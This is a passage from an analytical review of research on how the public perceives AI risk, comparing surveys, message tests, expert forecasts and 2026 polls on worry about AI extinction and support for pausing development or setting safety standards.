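People did talk less about climate change. Evensen and colleagues also examined almost 124 million tweets from the UK, and the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent between March and August 2020. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) likewise found that as attention to COVID-19 rose in six metropolitan areas across the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

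Studies that support the original idea rely mostly on tweets. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, found fewer climate tweets on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths. That measures what people were discussing, not how worried they were. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) reported that climate tweets also expressed less fear and anxiety when COVID-19 surged. But people who post about climate change during a pandemic are unusual, so their tone may not reflect how everyone else felt. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence mixed and cites work in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts.

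The pandemic was not a controlled experiment, because large climate protests and news of Australian wildfires also came between the two British surveys. These may have raised concern about climate change while COVID-19 lowered it. Evensen and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, since the pandemic affected their respondents far more directly. They suggest instead that climate change has become a permanent worry for many people in Britain.

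For AI, the closest test is still Hoes and Gilardi's, which compared worries about different harms from the same technology. They also asked participants how important other societal issues were. The answers could show whether AI warnings reduce concern about something like climate change, but the article does not discuss them. The pandemic studies suggest that the warnings would not reduce it much. AI may make climate change less salient by taking its place in the news and in conversation, while people remain about as worried about the climate as before.

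### The messages people say would move them

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings about AI work best, rather than whether warnings work at all. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 18 short messages to 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

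This method is called maximum difference scaling. In its simplest form, it scores a message by subtracting the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then dividing the result by the number of times it appeared. Each message appeared about 3,500 times here (1,063 people × 15 questions × 4 messages ÷ 18). A message picked as best 1,000 times and as worst 650 times would score (1,000 − 650) ÷ 3,500, or +0.10.

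Jobs scored highest and children second, with little difference between the three messages about children. Existential risk scored lowest and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, although it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The score only compares messages with one another. Each question produces one best pick and one worst pick, so the scores must average about zero, and some messages have to score below zero even if all 18 are moving. Existential risk scored lower than the other themes, but the test can't show whether an extinction warning would move people who read it on its own. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that such a warning would have a small effect.

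Each theme's score also depends on only three sentences. The mental health theme did badly mainly because of one message, in which a speaker described an AI therapist that made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average rises to zero. Different sentences about extinction might also have changed that theme's score, though they would have had to do much better to overtake the jobs theme.

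More importantly, Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure whether people who picked a message acted on it, for example by signing a petition, or whether reading a message changed any belief. Their focus groups also give a reason for caution about jobs, the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

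Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for groups it can mobilise on AI risk. The other two work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four want the public to demand regulation, and they hope that rules prompted by harm to jobs or children will also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it to finish last. But they also argue that campaigns on extinction have failed, and the test supports the strategy they recommend.

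They explain the result by saying that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more easily with dangers they can relate to their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of these explanations applies to AI. The last one fits best with the earlier polls, in which people seemed to fear a harm only once they could picture it. It also suggests why nuclear war could alarm the public without having happened. The researchers point out that when the television film *The Day After* appeared in 1983, schools taught about Hiroshima and millions of people remembered bombed cities.

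A more recent test gives the same idea some support. In *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the consultancy Engagious tested arguments for taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found it fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online, and reported a "sizable persuasive effect".

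That change fits the prediction that people read some accidents as signals of worse to come. But the consultancy changed the script between rounds instead of assigning the two versions at random. The full extent of the incident also became public between the rounds, so participants in the second round may have been more worried before they heard the script.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, supports the finding that authority persuades poorly. The argument from expert opinion did worst of all those tested. The arguments that most raised people's estimates of disaster were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, not dangerous new agents. The differences were small, and people rated every argument, including the control, between 2 and 3 for how compelling it was.

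### Trust, knowledge and control

If expert warnings persuade few people, trust may be part of the reason. Few people can check claims about AI themselves, so they may rely on their trust in the companies and officials in charge. In 2000 Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich reported that trust in authorities was linked to lower perceived risk only for hazards people felt they knew little about. If so, trust should strongly affect how people perceive the risk of AI, a technology most of them understand poorly.

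Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated the study with 1,070 people instead of the original 90 students, and 33 hazards instead of 25. Participants came from the United States, Germany and the Netherlands and were mostly young, with an average age of 27. This was a survey rather than an experiment, because the researchers did not manipulate trust. The paper names AI among the complex risks that may lead people to rely on authorities, but AI was not one of the 33 hazards.

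The original result did not hold. People with more trust perceived less risk at every level of knowledge, and the link was slightly stronger among those who felt they knew more. For each additional standard deviation of trust, perceived risk was .18 standard deviations lower at high knowledge and .15 lower at low knowledge.

Pauer and colleagues then tested personal control in place of knowledge, an analysis they had not fully specified in advance. Trust mattered more where people felt they had little control (−.13) than where they felt they had more (−.10). The difference is tiny, but statistically clear because the data contain 35,310 ratings. People may well feel they have little control over AI, but based on these figures, that should make trust only a little more important.

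The average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, show how catastrophic threats compare with an everyday hazard. On the control scale, 4 means "just the right amount".

| | Perceived risk to the country | Confidence in the authorities | How much people feel they know | Personal control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6.02 | 2.64 | 5.45 | 2.01 |
| Nuclear weapons | 5.71 | 3.59 | 4.29 | 1.79 |
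| Viral infections | 5.23 | 3.77 | 4.71 | 2.43 |
| Bicycles | 2.23 | 4.95 | 5.30 | 4.09 |

Of all 33 hazards, climate change had the highest perceived risk and the lowest confidence in the authorities, yet people felt they knew more about it than about almost any other. Participants who felt more knowledgeable also tended to see more risk (correlation of .20). This kind of familiarity therefore did not reassure them, which agrees with the finding that people who know more about AI tend to fear it more.

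### Question order

Researchers can change a risk rating by asking questions in a different order, without giving anyone new information. In *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*, Meier and Song (2025) had 1,352 American adults each rate one of four hazards: tornadoes, lead contamination, heatwaves or poor air quality. Everyone answered "How risky is [hazard]?" on a five-point scale, along with 13 more specific questions about the hazard's severity, its likelihood and their feelings about it.

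People who answered the general question first gave an average rating of 4.08, compared with 3.74 for those who answered it last. Meier and Song suggest that people asked about tornadoes think first of devastating winds, but give a lower answer if they have just considered how often tornadoes strike their own town. Questions about severity and feelings also received lower ratings when they came after questions about likelihood (2.98 against 3.29), while answers about likelihood were the same in either order. The general ratings of people who described themselves as analytical thinkers changed more than those of others, so surveying careful respondents does not prevent the effect.

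The 0.34-point gap is larger than the 0.25 to 0.28 points by which catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI on a scale of the same length. The comparison is rough because the questions and hazards differ, but it shows how small the effect of the headlines was. The gap is also a reason to distrust comparisons between AI polls that ask the main question at different points. A pollster who asks how likely an AI catastrophe is before asking how worried people are will probably record less worry than one who asks about worry first. Meier and Song didn't test AI, and the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is much harder to judge from experience than that of a tornado, so the effect of question order could be smaller for AI or even go the other way.

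### Which predictions hold, and for how long

The experiments support the psychometric paradigm's central claim that people respond to more than the expected number of deaths, and the nuclear label experiment provides the best evidence. They give weaker support to the prediction that a revealing incident will alarm people more than its direct harm would justify. None of them varied how new a technology seemed, so they do not test whether novelty increases fear. They also do not show that frightening people about AI makes them demand strict rules. Hoes and Gilardi asked about support for AI regulation in their second study, but their article focuses on how people judge the risks.

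Like the 2023 experiments with chatbots, most of these experiments lasted a single sitting, and participants heard no opposing arguments. Hoes and Gilardi did not question the same people again, so nobody knows how much of the 0.25-point rise remained a week later.

Non-experimental evidence suggests that such effects fade. The link between COVID-19 surges and calmer climate tweets was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. In Evensen and colleagues' British panel, having heard about any of six climate stories in the past year, including youth strikes, wildfires and melting glaciers, had no significant link to a change in how serious people thought climate change was. Google searches for "AI extinction", which Trippenbach and colleagues tracked from 2021 to 2025, peaked when AI scientists and company heads issued a joint warning in May 2023 and otherwise stayed very low.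 Searches about AI and suicide jumped after news reports of individual deaths. Searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably above zero only in August 2025, after one of those reports. Searches reflect curiosity more than conviction, but these suggest that a concrete event gets more attention than a warning.

The effect of describing a threat differently also depends on how settled people's opinions are. The experiments in *The As-If Machine* (2026) used AI to help people imagine how a distant policy risk might affect them personally. The closer the risk felt, the more people's attitudes differed, and this link was about 50% stronger for satellites than for science funding (0.62 against 0.41). Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites, and political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in people's views of it. Both differences suggest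 that people already had firmer opinions on science funding.

By the same measures, American opinion on AI has probably become harder to change since 2024. Coverage has grown, and liberals and conservatives have moved apart in how much they worry about AI ending humanity. The headlines Hoes and Gilardi used would probably move Americans less today than they did then.

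## Public rankings compared with expert estimates

Polls usually find that the public ranks AI below nuclear war and climate change as a threat to humanity. Whether that ranking is mistaken depends on what it is compared with. In the 1970s, psychologists could compare the public's risk rankings with death counts and with expert ratings, which followed those counts. There are no death counts for a catastrophe that has not happened, so researchers have instead compared the public's view of AI with the opinions of people who know the technology.

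### German citizens and AI academics

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI to rate possible developments over the next ten years. Each person judged 15 of 71 scenarios, rating how likely each was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how good or bad it would be overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to 100.

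The academics saw less risk than the public (19 against 35) and more benefit (15 against −5). Both groups judged the scenarios negatively overall, the academics slightly (−4) and the public more strongly (−20).

Brauner and colleagues also worked out how far each group's overall judgment depended on risk and on benefit. With the ratings written as fractions, so that 35 becomes 0.35, their formulas are:

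public: value = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

academics: value = −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

In overall judgments of AI, benefit counted about twice as much as risk for the public and about three times as much for the academics. This difference in weighting hardly explains why the public is gloomier. Putting the public's average ratings (0.347 for risk and −0.052 for benefit) into the academics' formula gives −0.20, the same result as the public's own formula. The academics' formula subtracts less for risk but starts from a lower baseline, and these two differences cancel out for the average citizen. The groups reach different overall judgments almost entirely because they see different risks and benefits in AI.

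The public's answers also seem to come from a single feeling more than the academics' do. People who saw more risk tended to see less benefit, as the affect heuristic predicts, and this correlation was stronger among the public (−.64) than among the academics (−.30).

Individual scenarios produced very different gaps:

| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood, academics | Likelihood, public | Risk, academics | Risk, public |
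|---|---|---|---|---|
| drives cars independently | 60 | 69 | −11 | 36 |
| knows everything about me | 35 | 44 | 74 | 61 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |

The academics thought driverless cars fairly safe and the public thought them fairly risky, a gap of 47 points. This resembles the old disagreement over nuclear power, though driverless cars are a use of AI with an accident record. The gap in perceived risk was only 13 points for losing control of AI, which has no such record, although the public thought this outcome much more likely than the academics did. The academics saw more danger than the public did in an AI that knows everything about them.

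The risk scale does not work well for catastrophes. Both groups rated an AI that knows everything about them as riskier than one that destroys humanity, probably because they rated the second lower for being unlikely. The question on overall value told people to assume the development came true, so likelihood can't explain why the public rated an AI that supervises private life (−51) as worse than one that destroys humanity (−43). Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that quick ratings of short scenarios capture feelings more than careful thought.

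The expert sample is also small, with only about 25 academics rating each scenario. Most of the 119 academics were from Germany, and 62 described their own knowledge of AI as basic or "well-informed" rather than expert.

### Worry set against odds of extinction

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each of 11 threats, including AI, would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects within 100 years. For *Existential Risks*, a student project at the University of York, Gaskell had 150 people rank the same threats by how much each one worried them. The survey took place in June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released.

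| Threat | Ord's odds | Worry rank (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) | 1 in 10 | 10th |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 5th |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 2nd |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 1st |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 3rd |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9th |

The rankings were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of .11, based on only 11 items). Gaskell found this concerning and took it as a sign that the public was unaware of the danger from AI. But people can worry about climate change because it is already doing harm, without thinking it likely to end humanity. Ord's odds are also one person's judgment, and other forecasters have given very different odds.

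The largest comparison of forecasters is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists in the various threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave human extinction by 2100 a 6 percent chance and the median superforecaster 1 percent. Both figures cover extinction from any cause, yet they are lower than Ord's figure for AI alone.

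The superforecasters also ordered the threats differently. They estimated the chance that each would cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and their median estimates were 4 percent for nuclear war, 2.1 percent for AI and 1.8 percent for diseases, natural or engineered. AI specialists put the chance for AI at 12 percent. Someone who ranks nuclear war first agrees with the superforecasters but not with Ord. Part of the difference comes from the question, since a nuclear war could kill a tenth of humanity without coming close to killing everyone.

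The forecasters' record so far does not show whether the superforecasters or the specialists are more likely to be right about long-term risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked 38 of the tournament's short-term questions and found the two groups about equally accurate. Both had underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the specialists 8.6 percent. People who did well on the short-term questions held much the same views about long-term risk as people who did badly.

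The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, its report on a survey from May and June 2026, found that the median expert's estimate depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe on the same scale by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow until 2030. If AI soon matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the estimate was 10 percent, compared with 15 percent for a catastrophe from any cause.

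In the fast case, the typical expert attributed two thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI, more than to nuclear war, pandemics and climate change combined. In the slow case, AI's share was about 30 percent. AI's share depends partly on how risks are classified. Several experts argued that AI would play a part in almost any future catastrophe, and a pandemic engineered with its help can count as either an AI risk or a pandemic risk.

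### How far AI researchers disagree

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, so a minority must have given very high figures. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the objection that the survey leaned towards alarm. AI Impacts replied in its *FAQ* that four differently worded questions had all produced medians of 5 percent or more.

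In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for such probabilities because the numbers hide how uncertain and varied their views are. In mid-2024 they asked 4,260 researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only 3.4 percent named existential risk, while 10.6 percent named malicious use, the most common answer. The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent may still worry more about fraud or propaganda.

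O'Donovan and colleagues also compared their results with a survey of the British public. As in Germany, experts saw more to gain from AI than the public did. Nine percent of researchers thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the public. But in Britain the two groups largely agreed about what could go wrong, with both most often choosing disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime.

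Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report much more alarming figures in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's reasons. The 272 experts estimated that 18 of 24 AI risks each had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions. With affordable precautions, five risks remained above 10 percent.

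Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, said in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) that risks at that level would count as intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, partly because "catastrophe" here included financial losses above $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much. Aviation regulators can also check their estimates against crash records, whereas these figures, as Saeri and colleagues caution, "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

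Some researchers have since become more outspoken. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. These reports suggest that the 2023 and 2024 surveys understate current concern, though they do not give a new typical estimate.

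### Experts without death counts

The classic contrast between experts who calculate risks and lay people who fear them depended on death counts. AI researchers have no death counts to use when they estimate the chance of extinction. They reason from arguments, analogies and their impression of recent progress, as a thoughtful lay person can, although with less knowledge.

Experts disagree a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Survey results therefore depend heavily on who answers. The audience at the Harvard event on AI catastrophe gave an average estimate of 50.5 percent before it began, about three times the researchers' average.

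Experts also show some of the habits psychologists found in lay people. In the Delphi study, experts ranked people's overreliance on AI twentieth for severity, but eighth when choosing their own top concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that salience may explain the difference, since the experts rated severity only within their own fields but chose top concerns from the whole list. Experts' judgments may also depend on who employs them. Slovic found that industry toxicologists were more optimistic about chemicals than those in government or universities. O'Donovan and colleagues found that AI researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much.

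Experts are sometimes more worried than lay people. In the 2026 panel, the median member of the public gave a 35 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62 percent and the median superforecaster 70 percent. The German public, by contrast, was more worried than the academics. Differences in the questions probably explain much of this reversal. People rating personal risk can answer with how they feel about a technology, while people forecasting an accident somewhere in the world within 25 years need to think about how often complicated systems fail.

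### Is dread a bias or a reason?

Even a perfect forecast would not settle how much dread should count. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein took up that question in *The Laws of Fear* (2001), his review of a collection of Slovic's papers. He argued that policy should generally follow the evidence on actual risk, because ordinary people make predictable mistakes. They judge danger by how easily an example comes to mind, so they buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake and drop it as the memory fades. Many also think of things as either safe or dangerous, without considering probability.

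In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that radioactive waste and nuclear accidents were among the public's top health concerns, while its own experts did not rank them at all. The experts considered radon gas in homes a serious danger, but the public ranked it near the bottom. The agency noticed that its spending seemed to follow the public's ranking. If the experts were right, that money would have saved more lives elsewhere.

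Sunstein quotes Slovic as saying that the public's idea of risk "reflects legitimate concerns that are typically omitted from expert risk assessments". Two hazards that kill the same number of people can differ in how much control the victims have over them, how fairly the harm is distributed and whether they threaten future generations. Joe Biden, then a senator, made a similar point in 1994 when he said that Americans knew coal dust killed more people than nuclear reactors but still feared reactors more. He thought it presumptuous to assume that a cost-benefit analysis would change their values.

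Sunstein's best reply is that the supposed reasons for public fears often explain little. Saying that people fear a hazard because they dread it is nearly circular. Concerns about control and fairness also fail to explain why people ranked smoking ninth and marijuana 85th in a list of 90 hazards, or pesticides far above X-rays. It is also unclear what makes a risk controllable, since nobody has to fly, yet people call the risks of flying uncontrollable. Sunstein prefers the political scientist Howard Margolis's explanation, that people overreact when they see a hazard's dangers but not its benefits. Many New York parents who had demanded the removal of asbestos from schools changed their minds when they learned that the schools would close for weeks.

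Sunstein proposed testing whether people misjudge how many die from each hazard and whether their fears follow those misjudgments. If both are true, errors of fact explain their disagreement with experts. Friedman's 2017 survey came close to this test, and its result favours Slovic, because mistakes about deaths could not explain why nuclear war worried people so much more than AI. A defender of Sunstein could answer that the survey asked about deaths in the previous year, while the errors that matter for nuclear war and AI are about the future.

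The two positions are closer than they first appear. Sunstein calls experts "genuinely obtuse" if they look only at the number of lives at stake, and accepts extra concern for dangers that are hard to avoid, cause great suffering or fall mainly on children, but asks that such values survive reflection. One way to test them is to state their weight openly. The Environmental Protection Agency did this when it tested the effect of adding 7 percent to the estimated value of reducing arsenic in drinking water, because people had not chosen the exposure and could not control it.

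The usual political sides in this dispute do not carry over to AI. In the debates over nuclear power and pesticides, deferring to experts generally meant worrying less. On extinction from AI, deferring to Ord or the median AI researcher would mean worrying more than the public's rankings imply. Someone who wants AI near the top of the list is therefore relying on Sunstein's argument for deferring to experts, but the experts disagree, so it is hard to say which estimate to defer to.

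### Two hazards with the same expected deaths

A hypothetical example helps separate differences in values from mistakes. Suppose a mining hazard kills 80 people every year, and an asteroid has a 1 in 100 million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people alive. The asteroid's expected deaths are also 80 a year (8 billion ÷ 100 million). Over a century, its chance of doing so is about 1 in a million, which is Ord's figure for an asteroid or comet.

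Someone who cares only about expected deaths among people now alive should rank the two hazards equally. But extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, which is a good reason to rank the asteroid first. Counting just one later generation of 8 billion people doubles the asteroid's expected loss to 160 lives a year.

There are also good reasons to rank the mine first. If all 80 victims come from a workforce of 8,000, each miner has a 1 in 100 chance of dying every year, while the asteroid exposes everyone to the same 1 in 100 million chance. The mine's deaths are also certain, whereas the estimate of the asteroid's odds could be badly wrong. Slovic's list of concerns therefore doesn't settle the ranking, because catastrophe and the effect on future generations make the asteroid worse, while unfairness makes the mine worse.

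Other rankings are harder to defend. If the asteroid were a thousand times less likely to hit, the person who counted one future generation would expect 0.16 lives lost a year and should rank the mine first. Someone who would keep the asteroid first at any probability, however small, must also rank it above diseases that kill millions. Sunstein worries about this neglect of probability.

Accepting Ord's odds while ranking asteroids above AI as a threat to humanity is also inconsistent. Either catastrophe would end humanity's prospects, so the two are equal in scale and in harm to future generations, but Ord's odds make AI 100,000 times as likely to cause one. Control and fairness make AI look worse, because people choose to build it and some of them profit while everyone shares the danger. Someone who thinks Ord's odds are wildly wrong can consistently rank asteroids first, because the disagreement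 is then about facts. Likewise, anyone who dismisses AI because it has not yet caused a catastrophe would also have to dismiss nuclear war between great powers, which has never happened either.

The wording of a poll determines which of these criticisms applies. Respondents who say that climate change *worries* them more than AI may be giving weight to people who are suffering now. A respondent who calls climate change the *more likely cause of extinction* is making a prediction, which may be wrong. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, considers extinction from climate change very unlikely, though it still counts climate change among the world's most pressing problems. It also ranks problems partly by how neglected they are, so a threat that already receives a lot of money and attention can rank lower without being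 less dangerous.

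## Whether fear of AI becomes support for safety measures

People can rank AI below nuclear war and climate change and still want strict rules for it. The psychometric paradigm predicts that the more they dread AI, the stricter the rules they will want, just as Slovic's respondents in the 1970s wanted stricter rules for other hazards they dreaded more.

Pollsters had a good chance to check this prediction for AI in September 2026. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei then published an essay asking the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

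### Four polls in September 2026

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes an online poll of 2,064 adults, commissioned by *Politico* and conducted from 13 to 15 September. CBS News published *Will AI harm humans?* on 18 September. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports the results of interviews with 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September.

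| Poll | Worry | Rules and pace |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | 63% see at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 48% would pause development, 31% would continue |
| CBS News | Most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Slow development, but do not stop it |
| AP-NORC | 64% say AI is developing too fast | About 80% say it is extremely or very important that the government keeps AI under human control |
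| Quinnipiac University Poll | 73% are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 86% support independent safety standards, 9% oppose them |

Most people were worried and most wanted rules, as the paradigm predicts. It is less certain that the worried people are the ones who want the rules, which the paradigm also implies. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, support for safety standards was 13 points higher than concern about human survival, so at least 13 percent of Americans support the standards without having said they were concerned. That is about half of everyone who expressed no concern. People evidently don't need to fear extinction to want companies to meet a safety standard.

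Fear also did not always lead to support for stricter measures. In the Politico poll, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, but only 48 percent chose a pause. So at least 15 percent of the sample saw that risk but did not choose a pause. That is nearly a quarter of the people who saw the risk, and the true share is probably higher.

This support often comes from fears other than AI escaping control. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 percent of people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent worried more about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report on the AP-NORC poll, notes that people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. The 86 percent combines people who want rules because of fraud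 or layoffs with people who fear extinction.

### When pollsters name a price

The Quinnipiac University Poll question on standards did include a drawback, with the words "even if it slows down AI development". But most Americans already think AI is developing too fast and see a slower pace as another benefit, so the question hardly tests what they would give up for safety.

The wish for a slower pace predates the September warnings. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports a share of 63 percent in February 2026, almost the same as the 64 percent AP-NORC found seven months later. The other answers differed more. In Pew's survey, 21 percent said the pace was about right or too slow and 16 percent were not sure. In AP-NORC's, 35 percent said about right or too slow, and almost nobody was unsure or skipped the question. People without an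 opinion seem to choose "about right" rather than "too fast" when they can't easily say that they are unsure, which makes the two-thirds figure one of the more reliable results in this field.

Support for stopping AI development depends much more on the alternatives a poll offers, and these differed across three polls. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked whether people supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. Politico asked whether AI is already "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, or whether it should continue because of the benefits. The Quinnipiac University Poll gave four options for the pace of development.

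| Pollster | Alternatives | Chose to stop or pause |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Support the pause or not | Just under two thirds |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause or continue | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options, including slowing down (47%) | 30% |

Concern about AI rose between the first of these surveys and the other two, so changing opinion is unlikely to explain the fall in support for a pause. The wording of the questions is a better explanation, since Politico's respondents had to weigh a pause against AI's benefits and Quinnipiac's could choose a milder measure instead. Many of the 47 percent who chose to slow down would probably have backed a pause if the only other choice had been to carry on. Campaigners for a pause and their opponents can therefore both cite accurate figures, either that a majority supports a pause or that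 fewer than a third of Americans want to stop.

The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about advanced AI, also used a two-way choice. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach. It also found that 86 percent favoured a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. An off switch is easy to support because it seems to have no drawbacks until someone has to use it.

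Support drops most when safety measures would mean falling behind another country. Politico's pollsters also asked whether it would be acceptable to reduce the risk by slowing down, even if that meant potentially falling behind other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents were split, although 63 percent of the same sample saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Those who saw this danger but opposed slowing down probably doubt that an American slowdown would remove it if China carried on, or they say "moderate risk" to express unease. They are less likely to be willing to accept a chance of human extinction to stay ahead of China.

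In AP-NORC's polling, about 80 percent of respondents called human control of AI extremely or very important, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. They rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to say which should take priority when the two conflict.

The party gap shows that something besides perceived risk shapes these answers. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, against 60 percent of Donald Trump's voters. On a pause, the gap was wider, at 58 to 44 percent. Suppose that, in both camps, 60 percent of those who saw the risk wanted a pause, along with 28 percent of those who did not. These invented rates reproduce the overall 48 percent:

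0.63 × 60 + 0.37 × 28 ≈ 48

The ten-point gap in perceived risk would then produce a gap of only about three points in support for the pause (0.10 × 32), but the actual gap was 14 points. Even if everyone who saw the risk wanted a pause and nobody else did, the gap would be ten points. Sampling error could explain the last few points, but most of the difference must come from something other than perceived risk. Trump's voters put more weight on keeping America's lead, and Trump has dismissed warnings that AI could end humanity.

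### Trust in whoever would enforce the rules

People who want rules also need to believe that someone competent will write and enforce them. Distrust of AI companies is widespread and should make rules more attractive. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, including 45 percent who had none.

But most Americans also lack confidence in the government on AI. University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* cites a Pew survey in which 67 percent had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI, more than the 59 percent who doubted that companies would develop it responsibly. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither party. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks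 Seriously* (2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new regulations but thought the government was not taking the risks seriously enough.

The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 91 percent want guardrails on AI, and a different survey found that 67 percent doubt the government's ability to regulate it. If both figures are right, at least 58 percent hold both views (91 + 67 − 100), though this is only a rough minimum because the figures come from separate surveys.

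Such people may well be thinking of a regulator other than the government in power. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, the top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations. The word "independent" in Quinnipiac's question about standards may therefore explain part of the 86 percent support, and a bill that gave the same powers to a federal department might get less.

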